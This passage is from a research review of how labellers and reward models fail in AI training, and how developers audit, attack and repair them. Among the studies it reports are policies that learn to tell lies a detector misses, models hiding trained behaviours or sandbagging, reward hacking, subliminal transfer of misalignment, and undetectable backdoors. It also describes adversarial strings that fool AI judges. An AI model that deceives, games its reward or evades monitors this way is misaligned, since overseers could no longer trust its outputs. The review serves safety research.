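Researchers have found ways to delay the collapse without outside evidence, but none of these methods can correct an answer that the policy consistently gets wrong. A small amount of outside evidence is much more effective. When researchers accepted a majority answer only if the proof-checking software Lean could confirm it, three models scored about as well as they did with true labels. Using true labels for 20 per cent of the problems also prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose the same number at random. Even a poor outside check can help if it isn't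 relied on too heavily. One verifier was right in only 25 to 39 per cent of the cases it approved, yet using it to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Using it to discard answers made results worse.

### When a bias travels with quality

A model in training can also influence labels that someone else produces. *Alignment Tampering*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes how this happens in preference training. Labellers usually compare answers from the model being trained, and they record which answer is better but not why.

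Suppose a model mentions a certain brand whenever it writes a polished answer and never mentions it in a plain one. Labellers choose the polished answer 80 per cent of the time. A reward model can predict these choices with a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. Because polish and the brand always appear together, the data can't show how much of that difference comes from each. If the reward model splits it equally, mentioning the brand adds about 0.69 points. Between two equally polished answers, the reward model will then give the one that mentions the brand a two-in-three chance of being chosen, and reinforcement learning will favour mentioning the brand everywhere.

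Every label in this example is correct because the polished answers were better, so no auditor, however skilled, would find an error by rechecking the comparisons. The fault is in which answers the model offered for comparison. The model need not have intended this, though a model with a hidden aim could produce the same pattern.

The experiments in *Alignment Tampering* amplified biases toward particular keywords, sexist messages, brand promotion and the pursuit of goals beyond what users asked for. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when the reward model only selected the best of several answers. Existing methods for making preference training more robust did not fully remove the biases without making the answers worse.

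AI labellers could help here, since a model can easily rewrite a polished answer without the brand and compare the two versions. But someone must first suspect that the brand is affecting the labels, and a labeller that shares the bias will also prefer the version with the brand.

### Traits that inspection does not reveal

Models often learn by imitating text that another model wrote, and they can pick up that model's faults, some of which are visible in the text. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that imitated programming solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six started hacking within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Removing the hacked solutions from the data prevented this.

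A model can pass other traits to another model through text in which nobody can find them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything other than numbers in the required format and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

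A model passed on a harmful trait in the same way. Cloud's team started with a model that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had it produce numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for models trained on numbers from a normal model. AI classifiers could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

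The main condition is that both models start from the same, or nearly the same, internal numbers. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to a Qwen model. A simplified version of the team's mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Let the student have parameters θ, and let the teacher be the same model after a small change δ, so its parameters are θ + δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the output. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

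ηJᵀJδ,

where η is a small positive step size. The product of this change with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different parameters, its own J would no longer match the teacher's and the argument would fail.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the transfer is also fragile. It depended on a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Excluding those places from training removed most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

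A developer can therefore reduce this risk by taking training text from a model with a different origin. The risk is clearer when a policy is trained to imitate text than when it is trained on pass-or-fail labels, which each carry at most one bit of information. But the experiments show that a collection can be harmful even if every example in it looks harmless.

### Judging work that has no answer key

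AI judges have done best on tasks where somebody can establish the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task where nobody can establish the right answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

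Before discussion, one expert researcher's preference matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent, counting only judgements that researchers made with strong confidence. This figure compares researchers from different discussions, so they had not simply persuaded each other. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 comparisons with an estimated human agreement of 77 per cent.

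The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices in 60 per cent of 92 comparisons. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 tests out of 20, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Nearly all the other models scored within that range. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

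The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had no discussion stage. Fable 5 also reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues suggest that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one fits it. They think future models could close the gap.

TASTE measures a judge's agreement with experts, because there is nothing better to measure against. Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore repeat their mistakes when used to label data.

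### Whether automated oversight hides its own errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens if developers hand AI safety research to AI agents. In the plan they examine, agents and people gather evidence on whether the next model secretly pursues goals of its own. If the evidence is reassuring, developers release that model, and it joins the research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the safety assessment could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

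Their argument concerns tasks with no clear criteria of success on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a larger one. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent's early reports contain 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90, the reports will be much better, but the remaining ten will all be kinds that reviewers miss. Reviewers will therefore find no mistakes in the next reports, which will look like proof of quality.

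The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the more convincing errors that Wen and colleagues found after training. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Correct research results can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten papers each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20 per cent. Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to share assumptions too, much as Kohli's nine judges shared mistakes. Other sciences correct such errors over time,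 when later experiments fail, but in safety research the first clear sign of an error might be the behaviour of a dangerous model already in use.

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, defended automated research in 2022 by arguing that judging research is generally easier than producing it, so people can benefit from work they could not have done themselves. This is clearly true of proofs that a computer can check. The 53 per cent agreement among Baig's researchers suggests that it is much less true of research proposals, though finished results may be easier to judge than proposals.

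*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a more modest plan, in which agents do only tasks whose success anyone can measure with a number, such as how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. Even an untrusted AI could do these tasks, which would give people more time to choose the measures, work out what could go wrong and interpret surprising results. frmsaul acknowledges that some questions are hard to reduce to such a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

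Bowkis and colleagues would probably object that the division is not so clean. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and the final number depends on all of these choices. But AI auditors have already been useful for this kind of work. Wang and colleagues planted biases in an AI judge, and Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited those biases. This is good evidence that AI can find known kinds of exploit in small experiments where researchers planted the fault and could check the agent's findings.

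The two usual remedies for harder tasks each solve only part of the problem. Developers can train agents on tasks that people judge well and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people judge badly, but they can't measure whether it has. They can also split a hard question into easier ones, but some of those will still need judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory method for recombining answers whose errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such methods on questions that experts can answer but the human overseers cannot, or on research projects finished after the agents' training data ends.

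## Searching for exploitable errors and proving there are none

A random audit estimates how often a labeller errs on ordinary outputs, which is a poor guide to the errors a policy might learn to exploit. A developer can search for those errors directly by trying to produce bad outputs that the labeller approves, or can try to prove that none exist. Finding one such output shows that an error exists, because anyone can check that the output is bad and that the labeller approves it. A failed search is harder to interpret, and a proof establishes only its formal statement.

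### Attacking a labeller

AI judges are often easy to fool. A typical judge takes a question, a response and the correct answer, and outputs yes or no. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave judges responses with almost no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6 per cent of them, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 per cent. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

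People picked those responses by hand, but *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search. The judge model generates short strings to which it assigns high probability at the point where a solution would appear, and a program extends the most likely ones to at most seven tokens. The program then submits each string as the whole response and keeps those the judge approves. A policy in training might well write such strings, unlike the gibberish that some other attacks produce.

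They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the judge approved at least one string on more than 90 per cent of the questions. This is a worst case, because the program could try hundreds of strings on each question. When they added the strings to a plausible wrong solution instead, the rate was 58 per cent for the most vulnerable judge and at most 23 per cent for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families.

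A judge that passes one search for exploitable errors can still fail another. Ten hand-picked strings almost never fooled Omni-Judge, a judge built for mathematics. But the strings that the automated search had found on other models fooled it on at least 96 per cent of questions in three of the four sets.

Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 18.4 per cent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks at the first attempt, and on 28.5 per cent after repeated attempts. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) proposes having an AI agent called BenchJack examine a benchmark for flaws before any model exploits them. The agent must produce a working exploit that gets the highest score without solving any problem, so developers can confirm its findings by running the exploit.

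### Repairing what a search finds

Li and colleagues also used their strings to repair judges. They trained each judge further on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers to approve, and half were bad responses to reject, many of which contained the strings. A judge based on Qwen3-30B approved at least one string from a separate collection on 98.3 per cent of questions before this training and 0.4 per cent afterwards.

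They then trained a small policy, with half a billion parameters, against each version of this judge. They did ten runs per version on competition mathematics and called a run collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs. With the original judge, five runs collapsed, as did three on a second set of problems. None collapsed with the repaired judge on either set. Most of the original judge's wrongful approvals went to empty responses, which the policy had learned to produce on its own. The repair also removed 99 per cent of these approvals.

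But the repaired judges could still be fooled. Li and colleagues repeated the search on two other models with a different random seed, which produced 3,954 new strings. On between 8.75 and 31 per cent of questions, depending on the judge and the method of repair, at least one of these strings fooled the repaired judge. The figure was about 10 per cent for the repaired Qwen3-30B judge. A search that drew on that judge's own likely outputs had found nothing in 807 attempts, so a developer who ran only that search would have thought the repair complete.

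The ten clean training runs are also a small sample. Even if each run had a 26 per cent chance of collapsing, all ten would avoid collapse about one time in 20. Gupta and Joshi add that only seven studies have tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Using training as the search

A developer can also train a disposable policy against the labeller and compare its reward with judgements from a better source. This tests the labeller on the outputs that a policy learns to produce, and can reveal faults that an attack misses. In Li and colleagues' work, the transferred strings fooled one specialised verifier on fewer than 4 per cent of questions, yet all five training runs against it collapsed. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the response.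 Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which a reward model withstood a direct attack but a policy learned to exploit it.

A training run that reveals no exploitable errors is weaker evidence. Omni-Judge had many known faults, but the small policy that Li and colleagues trained against it never collapsed, because that policy did not write the strings that would have fooled the judge. A different policy might write them. A run can also be too short to reveal errors. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit the biases that they did exploit, so a 50-step trial would have found none. If a policy can alter its own tests, its early attempts to cheat may fail and stop before a later attempt succeeds.

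The trial policy therefore needs to be at least as capable as the real one and trained for at least as long. For a frontier model, that could cost as much as the real training run.

### Auditing games

A developer with access to the internal numbers of a policy, or of a labeller that is itself a model, can look for faults there too. Researchers test such methods with auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which the model's hidden objective was to exploit 52 known biases of reward models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In another game, two of five models deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

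Kocher and colleagues propose a method for developers who still have a copy of the model from before the suspect training. The developers run both versions on ordinary web text and list the tokens that the later version most often favours compared with the earlier one. A model trained on documents about baking may favour the word "cake" even when the text is about something else. On models with planted biases, the list pointed to about a third of the biases. That would give an auditor a useful start, but the other biases left no recognisable mark on the list.

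*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

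Success also depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80 per cent of investigations when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It gave almost no advantage when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour and had then received the stronger training against confessing. A policy that finds an exploit during reinforcement learning learns it by doing, which is probably closer to the second case. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally.

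### Putting a lie detector into the labelling process

A tool that reads a model's internal activity could help produce labels, but the policy might then learn to defeat the tool. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when this happens. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the conversation. They trained a lie detector on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 and a lie the detector caught scored −1. A lie it missed scored 2, because the simulated raters preferred lies they did not recognise.

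Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies. A lie picked at random then earns, on average,

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is more than the truth earns only if t is below one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be enough to make honesty pay, provided the policy cannot tell which lies will pass. But policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85 per cent of their responses when the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of the lies in the data. They had learned to tell the lies that it missed. With a detector that caught 95 per cent, the policy lied in only 8 per cent of its responses.

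The rate of lying depended heavily on the training method. Cundy and Gleave also used DPO, which trains the policy directly on fixed pairs of answers, so the policy doesn't generate its own lies during training and get rewarded for the ones that succeed. These policies lied in fewer than 25 per cent of responses at realistic levels of detector accuracy. With GRPO, strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an honest starting model, brought the rate of lying down towards zero when the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies.

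Some of this honesty may not last as models improve. Cundy and Gleave suggest that when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies, the reward model was trained on too few successful lies to learn to reward them. A more capable reward model might learn this from fewer examples, and policies generally lied more when trained with a stronger one. But detectors also become more accurate as models grow. The experiments used one dataset and models of at most eight billion parameters, so the 70 per cent threshold may not hold elsewhere.

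Cundy and Gleave recommend having another monitor that is not used for labelling. Training does not directly reward the policy for evading that monitor, so its readings are better evidence of whether the policy has become honest than those of the monitor used for labelling.

### How much a failed search is worth

A failed search is evidence of absence to the extent that it would have succeeded if the fault had been there. Suppose a developer thinks a model is as likely as not to have a certain kind of fault. The search finds a share d of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the fault is there falls from 50 per cent to

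(1 − d) / (2 − d).

If d is 58 per cent, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a search that finds nothing leaves a probability of about 30 per cent that there is a fault. If d is 35.5 per cent, the probability is about 39 per cent. The search would have to find about 95 per cent of such faults to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

Repeating the same search helps less than the formula implies, because it tends to miss the same faults each time. Combining different methods is more useful. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of conversations from another auditing tool, Petri. It recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations with the summaries and 17 without them. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 with the summaries, down from 60 without them.

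Developers can estimate d only by planting faults and counting how many the search finds, and the estimate applies only to similar faults. d is unknown for any kind of fault that nobody has thought to plant. A failed search is therefore good evidence that a labeller doesn't make a known error, such as approving empty answers, but much weaker evidence that it makes no exploitable errors.

### Where absence can be proved

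A proof does not depend on such estimates, but it requires an exact definition of a correct label. The simplest method is to check every case. Suppose a checker compares whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. A computer can test all 100 million possible pairs. The answer checker with the 0.01% tolerance would pass, because the tolerance is always less than one for numbers in this range. The test would prove the checker correct for numbers up to 9,999, but its errors start at 10,000.

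Checking every case soon becomes impossible, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Engineers can sometimes prove from an ordinary program's code that it meets a written specification for every input. They have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only after revising the specification many times to match what they intended. Proving this for an AI judge of essays would be much harder, because the specification would have to define a good essay.

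Mathematics is more promising because proof-checking software can replace the judge. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a policy's proof, and if the kernel is sound, it never accepts an invalid proof. But somebody still has to translate the problem into Lean, and the formal statement may not match the intended problem.

Suppose a translator wants to say that every whole number between 3 and 5 is even, but writes "every whole number that is less than 3 and greater than 5 is even". No number meets both conditions, so the statement is true and has a trivial proof. Translators can also make mistakes by overlooking Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

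*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a program could prove the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to the statement. About half of the 398 came from one collection that used unproved statements as axioms, which a policy could cite. Many warnings may be harmless and the same fault can appear in several versions, so the totals are not error rates.

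Faulty statements can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. One model then solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any before. On another collection, models scored lower after people repaired statements that were weaker than intended. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the one he meant.

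AI models can help check translations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known answers, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the faults, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. Automatic translation is also an unreliable source of labels. Gupta and Joshi report that when one system translated answers into Lean and then proved them, 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were right.

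A bad translation usually affects a single problem, so it gives a policy little to learn from, as with the thin tests that Zhang studied. Faults in the software around the kernel are more likely to be exploitable, because one trick may work on every problem. A bug in Lean, fixed in version 4.20, let some proofs appear to succeed without the kernel properly checking them. At least three proofs reported for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. The Lean community has released a stricter checker that limits which axioms and tactics a proof may use.

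### Testing a labeller without correct labels

Formal methods can also test a labeller when nobody has any correct labels. *Labelling Data with Unknown References* (de Wynter, 2025) introduced the No-Data Algorithm, which adapts a technique from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering random challenges. The algorithm assumes that a correct label depends on a known list of criteria, called a rubric, and a rule for combining them. The labeller claims to know that rule.

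For each item, the labeller must produce a similar item and a provisional label. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random: whether the parts of the two items meet the individual criteria in the same way, or whether the whole rubric gives both items the same result. According to the proof, a bluffing labeller passes one round with probability 1/4 and r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, which is 1 in 64 for the three rounds used in the experiments.

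This bound applies to bluffing, but a labeller can be wrong without bluffing. The theorem about accuracy therefore assumes that the labeller bluffs on exactly the items it labels wrongly. This strong assumption failed in one test on strings of ones and zeros, where a simple program passed the challenges for every item although only 62.2 per cent of its labels were right. When the items came with a different rubric from the one it had learned, the program passed the challenges for only 4.8 per cent of items.

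A test on West Frisian text gave a similar result. Under the intended rubric, GPT-4.1 passed for about 87 per cent of items, and about three quarters of its labels were right. Under a mismatched rubric, it passed for about 1 per cent. The algorithm can therefore detect when a labeller is using the wrong criteria. But a labeller that passes may still make systematic errors, and the rubric itself may be wrong.

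### Faults that no efficient test can find

Some faults provably cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let the holder of a secret key change a model's decisions. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor and then sell customers advice on how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

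The first construction can alter any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model behaves like the original unless its input carries a valid signature. An auditor who can only submit inputs and see verdicts would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ.

Another construction defeats auditors who can read all of a model's internal numbers and its training data. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers to fit a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to any training method followed by obfuscation, a step that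 scrambles a program while preserving what it does.

The proofs all assume that certain problems have no efficient solution. The first construction relies on secure digital signatures. The construction with hidden patterns relies, for one kind of model, on the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points, here in many dimensions). For the other kind, it relies on the difficulty of finding a group of mutually connected points that somebody has hidden in a random network.

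Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, so a new algorithm could prove them false. In 2026, Daniel Simon claimed to have a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have undermined one of the constructions. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by mid-August, Aparna Gupte, Seoyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that the algorithm cannot work and that no better analysis could fix it.

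Smaller advances would not refute the theorems. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm that took less than exponential time, but whose running time still grew faster than every such power, would not contradict the assumptions, though a backdoor might need a longer key. If somebody broke one signature scheme, the first construction could use another, as long as a secure one exists.

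The signature construction is a limited threat to training labels, because reinforcement learning could not find a signature that triggers the backdoor. Reinforcement learning is itself an efficient procedure that submits outputs and receives verdicts, so if it could find such a signature, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. A reward model could therefore contain a fault that neither the developer nor the policy would ever find, though the policy could exploit it with help from someone who had the key. Seeing other people's triggers would not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such examples do not help anyone turn a new input into a trigger.

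Most labelling errors are also accidental, and the theorem does not show that accidental errors are equally hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that existing statistical methods would usually detect even faults planted deliberately by corrupting the training data.

The risk is more serious for a developer who gets a reward model from a supplier they don't trust, since no efficient test of the finished model can rule out a backdoor. The developer could instead require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers the developer provided, or use methods that remove the effect of a fault without finding it. Proving that training was done correctly takes a lot of computation, and it works only if the developer knows which procedure to ask for.

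## Training only on narrow data with trusted labels

A developer who cannot certify every label could train only on data where certification is possible. The data might be 10,000 answers to questions that competent people can settle, with several people checking each label without time pressure. Checking every label avoids the weakness of auditing a sample, which can find no errors even when some remain among the unchecked labels. No one has to judge work beyond their ability, because the model generalises from cases that people understand to cases that they don't.

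The plan works if a trusted set exists for the kind of task in question, its labels contain no exploitable errors, the model generalizes from it as intended to outputs that nobody can label, and the resulting system is useful enough that neither its developer nor a competitor goes back to training on everything. Patient checking can support the claims about the labels, but it can't show how the model will generalize, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

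The plan applies only to the last stages of training. It relies on the language model having first learned to predict a vast amount of text that nobody has checked. The 10,000 examples are far too few to teach medicine or programming, and can only bring out abilities that the model already has.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well this works when the trusted examples are easy and the real task is hard. They took questions from four public collections, covering science, arithmetic word problems and general knowledge, and sorted them by measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They trained a model on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. For comparison, they also tested the same model after training on hard questions, and with no examples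 at all. The share of the possible gain that easy training achieves is

(easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions. If a model scores 40 per cent with no examples, 50 per cent after hard training and 48 per cent after easy training, the share is 80 per cent.

With Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, the share was between 70 and 100 per cent for all six measures of difficulty in the main comparison. Some training sets consisted of only eight or ten examples in the prompt. The others had 160 examples, which the researchers used to adjust the model or to train a simple classifier on its internal activity. One careful person could check 160 labels in a day or two, so the result also supports using small curated datasets. Hase and colleagues think the examples led the model to use what it already knew, and do not conclude that it learned new skills from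 them.

Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data. Experts' accuracy is about 90 per cent on one of the collections and at most 72 per cent on a harder set of graduate-level questions, so labels for hard questions are often wrong. With assumed error rates of 10 per cent for easy labels and 20 per cent for hard ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did.

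The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, US eighth-grade examples (age 13 or 14) achieved 74 per cent of the possible gain, and third-grade examples (age 8 or 9) achieved 57 per cent. Hase and colleagues could test only hard questions that somebody had already answered, and they warn that the result may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

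None of these experiments trained a policy by trial and error, so they show how a model answers harder questions when nothing rewards it for wrong answers. A policy trained against a reward model that had learned from easy examples would search for outputs the reward model scores wrongly. Accuracy of 90 per cent on hard questions would offer little protection if the policy found the 10 per cent that the reward model gets wrong.

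### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A related method drops the demand that every label be right. For Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model stood in for people and a large one for an AI more capable than people. The team, at OpenAI, trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success as

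(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0, and one that ignored every mistake could score 1.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 per cent when the two models were closer in size. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20.

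That last result matters most for training labels, because a reward model labels everything the policy produces. It also affects whether a cautious developer could compete. A reward model that recovers a tenth of the gap is not much better than its supervisor, so the developer would lose most of the benefit of using a larger model to label.

Burns and colleagues found simple ways to improve results on some tasks. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label, raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the widest gap between models. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but gave only small improvements on language tasks and none for reward models.

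The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions and the student agrees with it on 85 per cent, both must give the same wrong answer to at least 15 per cent. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Yet larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that training finds whatever rule fits the labels best, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the mistakes.

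People's mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model will probably have learned a lot about how people behave, whereas GPT-4's training gave it little need to predict a much smaller model's errors. GPT-4 was also trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well. Abilities beyond any human's would appear less directly in such text, and weak labels might not bring them out.

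Later work has built on the same set-up. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) cites several theoretical papers on it and states the usual assumption that the strong model already represents the task well and the supervisor only has to elicit what it has learned. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies the case where the data change. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers now have AI agents trying to raise scores on measures like the share of the gap recovered.

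### Ratings that never change

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between the alignment researchers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre suggests another way to keep labels trustworthy. People would rate a large, fixed collection of descriptions of outcomes, taken from news reports, fiction or a computer program, and a reward model would learn from the ratings. Whatever writes the descriptions would never receive the ratings as feedback. A misleading description could still get into the collection by accident, but unlike in the case of the robot that held its hand in front of the camera, training would not produce more of them.

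Tyre then realizes that the reward model eventually has to train a policy, which can learn to exploit the reward model just as it would have exploited the people. Fixing the ratings protects the collection but not the reward model's predictions about outputs outside it. The reward model can still give the top score to a style of answer that nobody rated, such as dangerous instructions with cat emojis for spaces.

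Wentworth adds that a reward model can safely have small errors everywhere but must not have large errors anywhere, and its average error on the fixed collection does not establish this. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024) keeps the dataset fixed but continues to train the reward model on the kinds of output it most needs to judge, so that the policy is less likely to move toward outputs the reward model judges poorly. The dataset still limits what the reward model can learn this way.

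### Harder tests of easy labels and no labels

If even easy labels seem risky, a developer can try to do without labels by using unsupervised elicitation, which looks for a model's own distinction between true and false. One method, contrast-consistent search, adds "Yes" to one copy of a claim and "No" to another and records the model's internal activity for each. It then searches that activity for a pattern that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores across many claims. The hope is that truth is the most prominent feature that behaves this way. Another method picks the set of true-or-false labels that is most logically consistent and easiest for the model to predict from one another. On small training sets, those labels have worked as well as correct ones.

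Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that the usual tests overstate how well these methods work. In standard datasets, truth is often the most noticeable feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to the harder task.

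They first tested the methods on data where another feature competed with truth. The model saw two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, with a note that a professor favoured a particular answer, which the researchers had chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model.

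One task was to classify political statements by whether they were factually correct. Nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many candidate patterns. Similarly, when the task was to identify sexually explicit comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

In the next experiment, malicious examples were rare, as they would be for a developer looking for sabotage. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands from an AI agent. Safe sequences served an ordinary task, while malicious ones ended up running a dummy piece of malware. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned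 from them scored above 0.75. The classifier trained on statements about numbers instead of these sequences scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

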